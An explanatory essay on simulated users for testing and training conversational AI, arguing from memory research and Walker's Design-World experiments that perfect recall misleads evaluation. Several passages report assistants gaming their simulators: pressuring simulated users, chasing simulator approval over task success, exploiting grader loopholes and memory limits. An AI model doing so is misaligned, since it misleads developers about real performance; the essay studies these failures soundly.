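# Why simulated users for testing conversational AI need human limits of memory and attention

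## Simulated users and the limits of human memory and attention

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a program that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Both the program and the assistant are now usually large language models, which are neural networks that write text by predicting one word after another. Developers run these conversations to train assistants and to test them before release, assuming that an assistant that serves the simulated user well will also serve people well. But people skim, forget and mix things up, and language models do this much less, or in different ways. Whether a simulated user needs a particular human weakness depends on the weakness and on what developers use the simulated user for.

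### The simulation loop

A developer begins with a persona prompt, a written instruction telling a language model what kind of person to act as. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, describe the usual recipe as a goal plus a rule of behaviour, such as being concise. The model writes an opening message, the assistant replies, and the software adds the reply to the transcript and asks the model for the next user turn. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, write the step as drawing an utterance from a probability distribution:

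P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ)

Here uₜ is the next thing the user says, C is the whole conversation up to that point, and Ψ is the persona. Nothing in the expression gives early turns less weight than recent ones.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used version of this loop for customer service. In one task, an instruction hidden from the assistant describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop permits only the return or only the exchange, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. Davis is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The assistant has a written shop policy and functions for looking up and changing orders, and must ask Davis for the rest.

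When the simulated user ends the conversation, a short program scores the assistant. The score is 1 if the shop's database shows the return of the bottle and no other change, and if the assistant's messages contained the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise it is 0. Because the program only checks that the figures appear somewhere in the messages, an assistant could bury them in a page of text and still get a 1, provided the simulated user made the right decision.

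A fixed rule works here because Yao and colleagues wrote each task to have one correct outcome. When a task has no single correct outcome, developers often use a judge model, which is a language model instructed to grade the transcript. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) used a judge model to grade conversations with simulated drivers, and compared its ratings with human annotations of 37 conversations. The simulated user can also rate the conversation.

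Developers put the loop to three uses. One is comparing assistants. Yao and colleagues ran the same task several times, since both sides phrase things differently on each run, and measured how often an assistant succeeded every time. If c of n trials succeed, their estimate of the chance that k trials would all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An assistant that succeeds in four trials out of five has a success rate of 80%, but its pass^4 is only 1/5, or 20%. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, extended the comparison to technical support, where the simulated user can also act, for example by switching off airplane mode on a mock phone. Some of their personas have little technical knowledge.

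An assistant's test score can depend heavily on how difficult the simulated user is, and finding failures requires a more difficult one. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, searched automatically for instructions that make a simulated user hard to serve, for example by revealing information late, without changing its original goal. They counted only conversations in which the simulated user still supplied everything the assistant needed. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, the pass^4 of an assistant running on Google's gemini-3.8-flash fell from 32% with the standard simulated user to 10% with the difficult one.

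The remaining use of simulated users is training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. A simulated user can supply the conversation, the reward or both. *CollabLLM* (2025) estimates the long-run value of a reply by continuing the conversation with simulated users. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the reward is the simulated user's own rating, averaged over the turns, and assistants trained on this reward did better than those trained on an external judge's ratings. A fault in the simulated user does more damage in training than in testing, because training pushes the assistant towards whatever the simulated user rewards.

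The practical case for simulators is strong. Dou, Galley and colleagues, in *SimulatorArena*, call human studies "costly, time-consuming, and hard to reproduce". Yao and colleagues paid about $0.23 per retail task for the simulated customer in 2024, less than the $0.38 they paid for the assistant. Reinforcement learning increases the need for simulators because it requires many trial conversations, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this use of simulation back to early research on dialogue systems. Replaying recorded conversations is cheaper still, but it fails as soon as the new assistant asks something the old one did not. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives the example of a recorded "yes" that no longer answers the question. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in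 the Era of Generative AI*, add that a simulator lets researchers vary one trait of the user and see how the system's performance changes, which is hard to do with volunteers.

### The context window, and two meanings of attention

The context window is the text a language model can draw on when it produces its next words. In τ-bench, it holds the simulated user's instructions and the entire exchange with the assistant, and the software supplies all of it again at every turn. A person in the same conversation has to remember what the assistant said five messages ago or scroll up, while the model is more like someone who rereads the full transcript before each reply.

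Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, explain why so little gets lost on the way. Most language models use a design called the Transformer, which represents each word as a list of numbers. To build that list, the network takes a weighted average over its representations of the previous words, and engineers call this operation "attention". In simplified form the result is

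a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where each v represents an earlier word and the weights a add up to one. A word's weight need not shrink with age, so a name from the first page can count for as much as one from the last line. When a passage repeats, well-trained models give the repeated words a probability near one. People who read the same repetition predict it much less accurately.

Although their recall is near-perfect, language models sometimes fail to retrieve a fact from a very long context, as *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) points out. Yao and colleagues listed weak memory over long conversations among the possible faults of their own simulated user, and suggested that such faults might reflect the range of real customers. Lin and Tomlin disagree, arguing that a weaker model with a short context window does not fail in the ways people do.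 A simulated user can evidently make many mistakes without being forgetful in the way a person is. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user made errors at a rate of 40% in the older retail tasks and 16% in their new telecom tasks.

Human attention differs from the attention mechanism in a Transformer. Neuroscientists widely treat it as the mechanism by which the brain selects some of what reaches the senses for perception, learning or memory, according to *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines it as flexible control over limited resources and warns that its relation to the machine-learning tool is not always clear. For conversation, the important difference is timing. People select while reading or listening, and they can't go back to a spoken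 sentence they missed. A Transformer recomputes its attention weights for each word it writes, with all the earlier text still available, so a detail that carried almost no weight in one turn can carry the most weight three turns later.

### Working memory and chunks

Working memory keeps a small amount of information available for use over seconds. Its most famous measurement comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), though Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven was only a coincidence. In the experiments Miller reviewed, people who heard a list once could repeat about nine binary digits (ones and zeros) and still about five short English words, although each word carries roughly ten times as much information as a binary digit. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks, which are groups of items that a person holds in memory as one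 unit.

Miller illustrated this with a string of eighteen binary digits, more than any of the subjects could repeat after hearing it once:

101000100111001110

Someone who knows a simple code can split it into threes and rename each group, with 000 as 0, 001 as 1, and so on up to 111 as 7:

101 000 100 111 001 110 → 5 0 4 7 1 6

Six digits are easy to remember, and the listener can turn them back into the original eighteen. Sidney Smith, the psychologist who ran the demonstration, taught such codes to twenty people in five or ten minutes each. They could then repeat more binary digits than before, but fewer than predicted, because translating took effort while they were still hearing new digits. After long practice, Smith himself could repeat about forty binary digits.

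Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that seven is too high an estimate of how much short-term memory can hold on its own. People who hear a list of digits silently rehearse and group them, so their scores reflect these aids as well as storage. Cowan collected experiments that block the aids, for instance by flashing a large array too briefly for grouping or by making people repeat one word aloud while they take in the list. People then remember about four chunks on average, usually between three and five.

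One of the standard tests shows people a set of coloured squares, then shows the set again and asks whether one square has changed colour. Cowan's formula for the number of squares in memory is

k = N × (h + r − 1)

where N is the number of squares, h the share of real changes that a person detects, and r the share of unchanged squares that the person correctly calls unchanged. With eight squares and 75% on both measures, k comes to 8 × 0.5, or 4. Guessing at random gives 50% on both, and a k of zero.

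Researchers still disagree about how many items working memory can hold. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) list estimates above six from several laboratories. Their own experiments found a capacity one unit higher in a task that asks people to respond to features of a figure than in the squares test with a brief display. They attribute the difference to people using one unit in the squares test to keep the procedure itself active. Researchers also disagree about whether working memory has slots at all. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* summarises a rival account, in which people can hold any number of items but hold each one less precisely as the number grows. Four is therefore a sensible starting value for a simulator, but it is unlikely to be a universal constant. People can also take away more than four items from a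 conversation, because they have time to rehearse, group, reread and commit things to longer-term memory.

We can call that broader outcome retention, meaning what a person or simulated user can still use after the original text or speech is gone. A speaker can try to improve retention through restatement, which means saying a fact again in different words, and Lin and Tomlin remark that human dialogue has redundancy built in. Retention suffers from interference, the loss of memory for one thing caused by similar or competing information. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, shows that people made more errors as word lists grew longer, but the wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. People still remembered the words but had lost track of which belonged where. A customer who remembers both of Mei Davis's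 amounts but swaps them has made the same kind of error. Psychologists have found it very hard to distinguish interference from fading with time because, as Cowan notes, more material usually arrives while the time passes.

### Noticing, keeping and knowing beforehand

Suppose an assistant tells a customer, in the middle of a long message, that the shop will deduct a restocking fee from the refund. A week later, the fee surprises the customer. The customer may have skimmed past the sentence, read it and forgotten it, or not known what a restocking fee is. Moving the sentence to the top would help a customer who skimmed, restating it at the end of the conversation would help one who forgot, and explaining the term would help one who didn't know it. Only asking the customer about the fee afterwards would not reveal which problem occurred, and neither would testing with a simulated user that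 is just "worse" than a normal one.

Discussions of unrealistic simulators often confuse memory with prior knowledge. Oh and Linzen distinguish the two. They estimate that a child has heard at most 100 million words of English by the age of twelve, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. That is why a model can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo" when many readers cannot, and limiting the context window would not change this. In Lin and Tomlin's teaching example, a language model playing a beginner in linear algebra accepts any explanation at once, and may correct the teacher or go on to prove a graduate-level theorem. Google Research's *ConvApparel* also names unrealistic knowledge as a fault of simulated users, along with unreasonable patience, which is a separate problem from both memory and knowledge.

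The limits affect one another. A person cannot remember what they never noticed, and prior knowledge affects how much fits into a chunk. In Cowan's example, a reader who knows the acronyms FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS can remember "fbicbsibmirs" as four chunks instead of twelve letters. A simulated user with room for only four notes can therefore still remember more than a person with four chunks, because it recognises more patterns and can write more into each note. It can also fill gaps from what it learned in training. Wang and colleagues prevented this in one of their reading tests by writing ten fictional biographies, whose details neither the people nor the models could have known in advance.

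## The argument that perfect recall misleads testing and training

In July 2025, Lin and Tomlin argued that simulated users are too easy to talk to, and that perfect memory is one of the reasons. They were writing about training, but the argument applies to testing as well. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. Developers choose or train assistants by how well they do with a simulated user.
2. Training exploits any feature of the simulated user that makes success easier, whether or not people share it.
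3. A simulated user that retains everything never does worse because a message contained too much.
4. The assistant therefore has no reason to be brief, to repeat or summarise what matters, or to spread information over several turns.

Marilyn Walker made an earlier form of the argument in the 1990s, using simulated speakers with adjustable memory.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that training will exploit flaws in the simulated user. Lin and Tomlin give the example of a message that pressures the simulated user into cooperating. A person might refuse, but if the message earns a high reward, the assistant will learn to send it with enough training. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes the result as an assistant that optimises for the simulator's approval instead of success at the task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) provides some evidence that this happens. An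 assistant trained with a very predictable simulated user kept earning high rewards while its scores with a different simulated user fell. That case did not involve memory, but training could exploit perfect memory in the same way.

A fault in a simulated user can become a fault in the assistant trained with it. Lin and Tomlin give the example of a simulated algebra student who understands every explanation at once. A tutor trained with this student gets the same reward for a poor explanation as for a good one, so it never has to learn to explain well. This student's fault is knowing too much, but Wang and colleagues make the same prediction about memory. They expect tutors trained with simulated students who retain too much to overestimate real students.

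Lin and Tomlin illustrate the problem of memory with programming and research. A coding assistant may reason well about a change of 10,000 lines, but programmers rarely submit changes that large, because a colleague has to check them. The assistant would do better to split the change into pieces and take the reviewer through them in order. A research tool can search hundreds of websites and write a book-length report, but that is no help if the user cannot use it. Lin and Tomlin think what people can take in already limits these products more than what the software can produce. They connect this with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too large or difficult for people to check unaided. A realistic simulated user would reward an assistant for making its work easier to check.

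The argument has a gap, because having no reason to be brief does not by itself make an assistant long-winded. Something else has to favour length. One possible reason is that a longer message is more likely to contain what the user needs, and the extra material does no harm if the user forgets nothing. In *KnowSim*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) point to another reason, which is that training on human preferences encourages comprehensive answers in a single message. Long answers are common. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), assistants advised simulated people who had learned that day that a close relative had dementia, and 89% of the assistants' turns were longer than 160 words. These long answers are consistent with the argument, but preference training could produce them without simulated users.

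Memory is only one of eight faults that Lin and Tomlin list, each with a gap that it leaves in the assistant's abilities:

| Fault in the simulated user | What the assistant fails to learn |
|---|---|
| Knows too much | How to teach people something new |
| Remembers too well | How to communicate efficiently and be understood |
| Is too helpful | How to work with people who volunteer little |
| Loses the thread in long conversations | How to adapt to one user over time |
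| Makes things up | How to take in everything a user says |
| Lacks variety | How to serve people who are not typical |
| Has no consistent knowledge or beliefs | How to share useful information and win people over |
| Has no real stake in the goal | How to help in more than basic ways |

The right-hand column contains predictions, and Lin and Tomlin offer no training experiments to support them. Evidence from training runs came later.

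Lin and Tomlin propose a remedy for the memory fault in a second post, *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?* (2025). The software around the language model would summarise earlier parts of the conversation, or move them into a long-term store, so that the simulated user no longer had the exact words. The simulated user might then say that it had forgotten the details of an earlier proposal and ask to see it again. Lin and Tomlin expect this to discourage assistants from dumping information on the user. That would work only if the request put the assistant at a disadvantage, for example by using up one of a limited number of turns. The simulated user would also ask only when it noticed that it had forgotten something.

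### Twelve facts or four

The following numbers are hypothetical. A user needs three particular facts to make a decision and fails without all three. The assistant can send one of two messages. Message A contains twelve facts, always including the three. Message B contains four facts and includes all three needed ones 90% of the time.

With perfect recall, the user succeeds every time with A and 90% of the time with B, so A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.9. Now suppose that the user keeps only four facts, at random, from whatever the message contained. Message A offers C(12, 4) = 495 possible sets of four. A set that includes the three needed facts has room for just one of the other nine, so only nine of the sets are any use:

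9 / 495 ≈ 1.8%

Message B contains only four facts. The user remembers them all and still succeeds 90% of the time, far more often than with the message that won the test.

More generally, a user who keeps k of the twelve facts in message A succeeds with probability C(9, k − 3) / C(12, k).

| Facts the user can keep | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 90% |
| 6 | 9.1% | 90% |
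| 8 | 25.5% | 90% |
| 11 | 75% | 90% |
| 12 | 100% | 90% |

The reversal does not depend on a memory of exactly four. Losing one random fact out of twelve is enough to put B ahead.

The result also assumes that the user reads the whole message, cannot group related facts into chunks, and asks no follow-up questions. Keeping only two of the three facts earns no credit. With partial credit, A would score 33%, because the user keeps a third of its facts, and B would still score at least 90%. The most important assumption is that forgetting is random. Someone who knows which three facts matter while reading will remember them, so for that person A succeeds every time and the original ranking was correct.

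Rereading changes the result too. Let r be the probability that a user who has lost a needed fact goes back to the message and finds it. The success rate with A becomes

1/55 + (54/55) × r

because 9/495 is the same as 1/55. Rereading doesn't help with B, which fails only when a needed fact was never there. If half of the users go back, A succeeds 51% of the time. A overtakes B only when r passes about 0.9, and reaches 100% when everyone goes back. But rereading takes time. Suppose that every user who lacks a fact rereads the message, including those with B who search in vain, and that the developer deducts a little from the score each time. B is ahead again once the deduction exceeds about 0.11.

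Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in scores into a strong tendency. Suppose a training procedure repeatedly compares the two messages and favours whichever one succeeded. With a simulated user who has perfect recall, the messages tie in 90% of comparisons and A, the longer message, wins the other 10%, so every adjustment favours A. With the user who keeps four random facts, B wins about 88% of comparisons and A wins fewer than one in 500.

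Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, discuss a condition that the simulated user with perfect recall breaks here. If M is an assistant's performance, U the real users and U* the simulated ones, then for any two assistants

M(A, U) < M(B, U) should imply M(A, U*) < M(B, U*)

The condition is that simulated users rank assistants in the same order as real users do. Bernard and Balog consider this too weak, because a simulator can rank assistants correctly and still predict their scores badly. If real users would give two assistants 0.1 and 0.2, a simulator that predicts 0.05 and 0.8 satisfies the condition. Bernard and Balog also argue that a simulator for testing should predict performance, while one for training should behave as people do, turn by turn. In their experiments, the simulator that was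 better for one purpose was sometimes worse for the other. A memory limit that corrects the ranking of assistants may therefore still be poor for training.

### Rereading and taking notes

Many people read an assistant's answers on a screen, where they can scroll up and reread them. This may make the forgetting in the illustration harmless, but only for users who know there is something to look for. A customer who skimmed past a restocking fee has no reason to check. People on the phone cannot skim a long reply or reread it, as Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVA-Bench*, a test for voice assistants.

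Length can also cause problems that have little to do with forgetting. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) cites an experiment in which longer dialogues with more information increased mental effort and made people more inclined to stop using the assistant. It also cites an experiment in which people were better at noticing faulty AI reasoning when the explanation was of medium length than when it was short or long. A simulated user that penalized every extra sentence would therefore teach an assistant to leave out too much.

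A developer can build rereading into the simulator. Balog and Bakken did this for simulated schoolchildren taking a reading test in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026). One version reads the text once and answers every question from at most four statements it remembers. Another returns to the text for each question and retains at most two statements. A simulated user of a chat assistant could switch between these behaviours, but the developer would need to know how often real users scroll up.

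Notes help in a similar way. In the illustration, someone who remembers four facts and writes down four others has eight, which raises the success rate with A only to about 25% if both sets are chosen at random. But people don't take notes at random, and those who already know what they need can write down the right three facts and lose nothing. Notes help less when a fact's importance only becomes clear later, as with a medical instruction that matters only if a symptom appears. How much a simulated user needs a memory limit therefore depends on the task. A programmer with a searchable file needs less help with memory than a patient listening to advice over the phone.

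### How much of a person a simulator needs

Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, make a broader case for realism. They describe a "superuser" effect, in which language models know more than most people and give answers that are too perfect. Developers want this from an assistant, but not from a simulated user. The deeper problem, they argue, is that a language model may know what patience is, but its training data does not show how a person's patience changes during an interaction. They make a similar point about working memory, shifts of attention and biases in decision-making. They propose combining a language model that writes the user's words with explicit models from cognitive science, for instance of how people update their memories or allocate attention.

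Balog and Zhai cite chess research to show why an assistant must adapt to its partner. In that research, a team did better with an engine adjusted to the weaker partner's level than with a stronger engine without that adjustment. This result supports adaptation in general but does not show that a simulator needs a working-memory limit. Balog and Zhai also write that simulation "does not need to be perfect to be useful", and that a perfect simulator would probably be as hard to build as artificial general intelligence.

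Lin and Tomlin also accept that "partial models" may be enough, meaning simulators that reproduce only the behaviour that matters for a particular task. This narrows their argument considerably. The flaw in perfect recall is that systems aren't penalised for overloading the user, and a developer might correct that without simulating memory at all. Balog and Zhai's earlier book, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), offers a practical standard by judging a simulator ultimately on whether it predicts how a system will perform with real users.

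KnowSim is a partial model of this kind. Lee and colleagues divide a topic into concepts, record how well the simulated user understands each one, and require some concepts before others. They then calculate a load for each turn, in which unfamiliar concepts count for more. When the load exceeds the user's capacity, the user learns less from that turn. Their overload score for a conversation of T turns is

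(1/T) × Σ min(1, Lₜ/τ)

where Lₜ is the load in turn t and τ is the capacity. A dense answer about lymphoma can therefore teach a simulated doctor something and a simulated patient nothing. But the simulated user never forgets a concept during the conversation.

Lee and colleagues compared the simulator, KnowSim, with 705 conversations between people and assistants. For pairs of assistants or teaching styles where people's results clearly differed, KnowSim favoured the same side 73–74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It also did better than three simpler simulators. This is good evidence that a simulator can be useful even if it never forgets, although KnowSim was wrong in about a quarter of the comparisons. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the overload rule, because KnowSim also tracks prior knowledge. In addition, an assistant gets no credit for reminding a user of a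 concept the user has already mastered, and one of the measures penalises the reminder, even though a person who had forgotten the concept might welcome it.

An even simpler option is to penalise long messages directly and leave the simulated user unchanged. Bogavelli and colleagues use a judge model to rate whether spoken replies are brief enough, and a conversation fails their test of user experience if that rating is too low. Agreement between their judge models and human raters on four measures ranged from 0.78 to 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges therefore rate conversations much as people do, but the comparison did not measure what a caller would remember. In the illustration, a penalty of more than 0.1 on message A puts B ahead, even for users who reread everything and are better off with A. The developer still needs evidence from people to set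 the penalty.

Excess knowledge or helpfulness may well do more damage than excess memory. Lin and Tomlin describe a simulated patient who volunteers symptoms unprompted, so that an assistant playing the doctor never learns to ask good questions. A memory limit would not fix that. *Flipping the Dialogue* reports that replacing an ordinary simulated user with a model trained to play users reduced the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 74.6% to 57.4%, which shows how much other kinds of realism can matter. In a short exchange about returning a water bottle, there may also be little to forget. But correcting these other faults would not correct excess memory, because a simulated patient who knows little and volunteers little but remembers every word would still reward the doctor for giving all the instructions at once.

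### When the limit itself misleads

A memory limit can also be unrealistic. Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026), in *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, found that people often misremember facts, while language models with restricted memory mostly lose them. Some of these simulators matched people's average score, but none had difficulty with the same questions as people. In training, an assistant may learn to repeat everything equally if its simulated users lose facts at random, but to keep two refund amounts well apart and say clearly which is which if they confuse similar facts.

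What a simulated user keeps is just as important. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that a capable language model chooses the most relevant statements for their simulated pupils and paraphrases them accurately, whereas a real child may remember an irrelevant detail and miss the point. In the illustration, such a simulated user would have room for only four facts, but if the model could tell which three facts in message A were needed, it would keep those and still reward the long message. Random forgetting errs in the other direction, because a vital warning is as likely to be lost as a passing remark.

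An assistant can also learn to exploit a memory limit during training. Wang and colleagues' simulated user has four places for notes, but each note is a free-form summary. An assistant trained with it could learn to arrange twelve facts under four headings so that the simulated user copied them all down. Headings help people too, but not enough for them to remember twelve unrelated facts. Lin and Tomlin describe a version of this problem in *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, warning that developers could build arbitrary decisions into their simulators. They ask whether developers could base those decisions on similarity to real human interactions, which would require records of what people notice, forget and ask to see again.

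## Early simulations of speakers with adjustable memory

Marilyn Walker's simulations of the 1990s grew out of 55 recorded conversations between callers and the host of a radio show on personal finance. Walker found in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* that about 12% of the utterances repeated something a speaker had already said or implied. In *Experimentally Evaluating Communicative Strategies*, Walker (1994) quotes a call in which the host puts a family's tax credit at 400 dollars. The caller questions the figure, the host confirms it, and they move on. Moments later the host says "So we have 400 dollars" before turning to what the arrangement could cost the caller.

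Walker called such remarks informationally redundant utterances. By the formal definition, an utterance is redundant if its content follows from an earlier utterance, or if an earlier utterance presupposes or implies it. These remarks were a puzzle because the standard rule told speakers not to say what the hearer already knows or can infer. Grice had proposed a version of the rule in 1975, and researchers built it into programs that planned what to say. Walker identified four assumptions behind it:

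1. **Unlimited working memory:** everything a person knows is available for reasoning at any moment.
2. **Logical omniscience:** a person draws every conclusion that follows from what they know.
3. **Fewest utterances:** speaking is the only effort worth saving.
4. **No autonomy:** hearers accept whatever a speaker asserts or proposes.

A simulated user with the whole transcript in its context window nearly meets the first assumption, and a very agreeable one meets the fourth. Linguists kept making similar assumptions for a long time. Crone (2017), in *Redundancy and awareness in discourse*, still describes perfect memory and logical omniscience as typical idealisations in models of conversation.

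Walker found three uses for the redundant remarks. Some show that the listener has heard and accepted a point, as when a caller echoes the host's "without penalty". Others spell out a conclusion. The third kind, which bears most directly on memory, brings a known fact back to mind. In one call, the host advises a woman to spread her money out because all her certificates run for six months. After 14 utterances about retirement investments, the host repeats both the advice and the fact about the certificates, then warns against putting all one's eggs in one basket. The caller needs to have the certificates in mind to follow the warning.

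The recordings give some statistical support to this explanation. If people reason only from facts they currently have in mind, they should usually state a conclusion soon after someone mentions the facts it rests on. Walker counted a fact as still in mind if someone had mentioned it within the last two turns. By that measure, the relevant facts were still in mind for 24 of the 32 spoken conclusions (75%), but for only 43 of the 82 paraphrases (52%). The difference is statistically significant, but two turns is a crude measure of what someone has in mind, and Walker accepted that recordings can give only weak support to claims about mental processing.

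Walker (1995), in *Limited Attention and Discourse Structure*, illustrates how easily a listener can lose track of a fact. A caller says "my daughter is working", the host interrupts to ask the caller's name, and the caller resumes with "as well as her uh husband". This is easy to follow. When Walker added two turns in which the host checks the spelling of "Hank", the same continuation became hard to understand. Restating that the daughter is working would make it clear again. The judgement that the longer version is harder is Walker's own, about an invented dialogue, and Walker suggested measuring people's reaction times to test the theory behind it.

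### Landauer's memory model

To test whether repetition compensates for limited memory, Walker needed speakers whose memory could vary while everything else stayed the same. The memory came from a model by the psychologist Thomas Landauer. Landauer (1975), in *Memory Without Organization*, asked how much of human memory a store with almost no structure could imitate. It works as follows:

1. The store is a three-dimensional space full of places that can hold facts. A pointer marks the current place.
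2. When a fact arrives, the program writes it at the pointer. The pointer wanders at random, a short step at a time, whether or not anything new arrives.
3. When the same fact arrives again, the program writes another copy wherever the pointer is by then.
4. To recall a fact, the program searches outwards from the pointer in all directions, up to a fixed distance called the search radius. It cannot use a fact beyond that radius, although the fact is still in the store.

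In Landauer's model of memory, facts are stored close together only if they arrived at about the same time. He compares this to a garbage can, where coffee grounds and orange peel end up side by side without anyone sorting them.

Two familiar features of human memory follow from this design. Recent facts are easier to recall because the pointer has not wandered far from them, and frequently repeated facts are easier to recall because they have more copies. A radius of 1 covers seven places, the pointer's own and its six neighbours. A radius of 2 covers 25 places and a radius of 3 covers 63. In one of Landauer's simulations, the store had 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 places and the radius was 3. Long after a fact has arrived, when the pointer could be anywhere, the chance of finding a single copy is therefore

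63 / 343 ≈ 18%

If n copies arrived far apart in time, their locations are unrelated, and the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.18)ⁿ

or 33% for two copies and 80% for eight. Two copies stored in quick succession add much less in the long run, because they sit next to each other and the same searches find or miss both. Over a short interval they can be better than spaced copies, since the pointer is still near both of them. The value of a repetition in this model therefore depends on its timing as well as on the listener's memory.

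Walker used a larger store of 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 places and varied the search radius from 1 to 16. Walker and Rambow note in *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions* that a speaker with a radius of 1 remembers only the last few facts. A radius of 7 covers 575 places, or 14% of the store, and a radius of 16 covers nearly everything. The limit also affects reasoning, because the simulated speakers could use only the facts within the radius when they made plans or judged a proposal.

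It isn't clear which radius corresponds to a person. Walker assumed that people fall in the middle of the range, and wrote that a radius of 7 reproduces human results from a 1962 memory experiment by Hellyer. Landauer compared the model with Hellyer's data using a smaller store and a radius of 3, and chose these settings to show a general resemblance, without formally fitting them. The share of the store within reach is similar in the two cases, 14% and 18%, but this doesn't establish that a radius of 7 represents human memory, especially in a task that no person had tried.

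### The furniture task

In Walker's simulation, Design-World, two programs, called agents, furnish a two-room house by talking to each other in a simple artificial language. Each agent owns 12 pieces of furniture, and each room needs four. The pieces are worth between 10 and 56 points, and both agents know all the values at the start. They take turns proposing a piece for a room, and the partner accepts it or rejects it in favour of something better. One finished house in Walker's examples is worth 434 points.

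An agent with limited memory may forget that it owns a valuable piece of furniture and never propose it. It may forget what a proposed piece is worth and be unable to compare it with an alternative. But if it can think of no alternative, it can accept the piece without knowing its value, since any furniture is better than none. The agent may also forget that a piece is already in a room and offer it again, which puts an invalid step in the plan if the partner has forgotten too.

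Suppose an agent called Bill wants to propose the green rug, which is worth 56 points. Under the All-Implicit strategy, Bill sends only the proposal, "let's put the green rug in the study", and the partner, Kim, has to search memory for the rug's value. Under the Explicit-Warrant strategy, Bill first sends a warrant (a reason for accepting a proposal), "Putting in the green rug is worth 56", and then makes the same proposal. Kim already knew the value, so the warrant is redundant by the standard rule, but it makes the value easy for Kim to recall when deciding whether to accept.

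The reminder doubles the number of messages in a proposal, and Walker's measure of performance takes that into account. It is the quality of the finished plan minus the effort that both agents spent on it:

performance = plan score − (c × messages) − (i × inferences) − (m × memory steps)

In the scoring, c, i and m are the points deducted for one message, one inference and one step of a memory search. When c is 1 and m is 0.01, a reminder raises the score if it saves more than 100 search steps and does no other harm. When c is 10, reminders for eight pieces of furniture deduct at least 80 points, a large share of the score for a house worth 434 points.

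### What happened to the green rug

In the standard version of the task, the plan score is the total value of the furniture, and invalid steps earn nothing. Walker's *Discourse and Deliberation* (1994) compared the two strategies at nine memory radii, with 100 dialogues for each strategy at each radius. With a one-point penalty per message and no penalty for searching memory, reminders made performance worse at radii of 3, 4 and 5. With a penalty of 0.01 points per search step, reminders improved performance at every tested radius from 3 upwards. The saving was substantial at a radius of 16, because an agent that can search its whole memory does a lot of searching. With a 10-point penalty per message and no penalty for searching, reminders made performance worse at radii of 1 to 5.

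Reminders could do harm because they also take up room in a limited memory. In this model, new facts push older ones out of reach, so an agent that has just heard the rug's value may no longer recall the lamp or the couch it could have offered next. In the standard task, remembering what furniture is available matters more than knowing exactly what each piece is worth. This matters to anyone building a memory-limited simulator, because an assistant trained with one in which repetition takes up no room would learn to repeat too much.

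The outcome changed again when Walker changed what counted as success. In one version, a plan earns no points unless the agents agree on the reasons for each choice, meaning the value of each piece. Walker compares ordinary tasks, which don't require this agreement, to negotiations between a union and management, who can accept the same deal for different reasons. When the agents had to share reasons, reminders helped at radii of 2 to 11 even when searching carried no penalty. They still helped at radii of 3 to 11 when the agents lost 10 points for each message, which Walker had not expected.

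### Results across tasks and memory settings

The longer paper extends the comparison to other tasks and other kinds of repetition. In one task, a single invalid step reduces the score of the whole plan to zero. The repetition tested in this task is a closing remark, in which an agent confirms that the rug is going in the study and adds that it is no longer available. In another task, only pairs of the same colour count, and each pair earns 50 extra points if both agents notice it. Here an agent can mention the purple couch they have already placed before proposing a purple rug. The pair can be in one room or split between the two rooms, and a split pair is harder to notice because the agents placed the first piece longer ago.

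Walker grouped the memory settings into low (radii of 3 and 4), middle (6 and 7) and high (11 and 16), and ran 200 dialogues for each strategy in each group. The table compares repetition with the All-Implicit strategy. Each step of memory search deducts 0.01 points in the second row and nothing in the other rows. The numbers in brackets are test statistics, which show how reliably the scores differed but not by how many points. A value above 3.88 is significant at the usual 5% level.

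| Task | Fact repeated | Cost per message | Low memory | Middle memory | High memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Value of the piece | 0 | No clear effect (0.29) | No clear effect (2.79) | No clear effect (0.39) |
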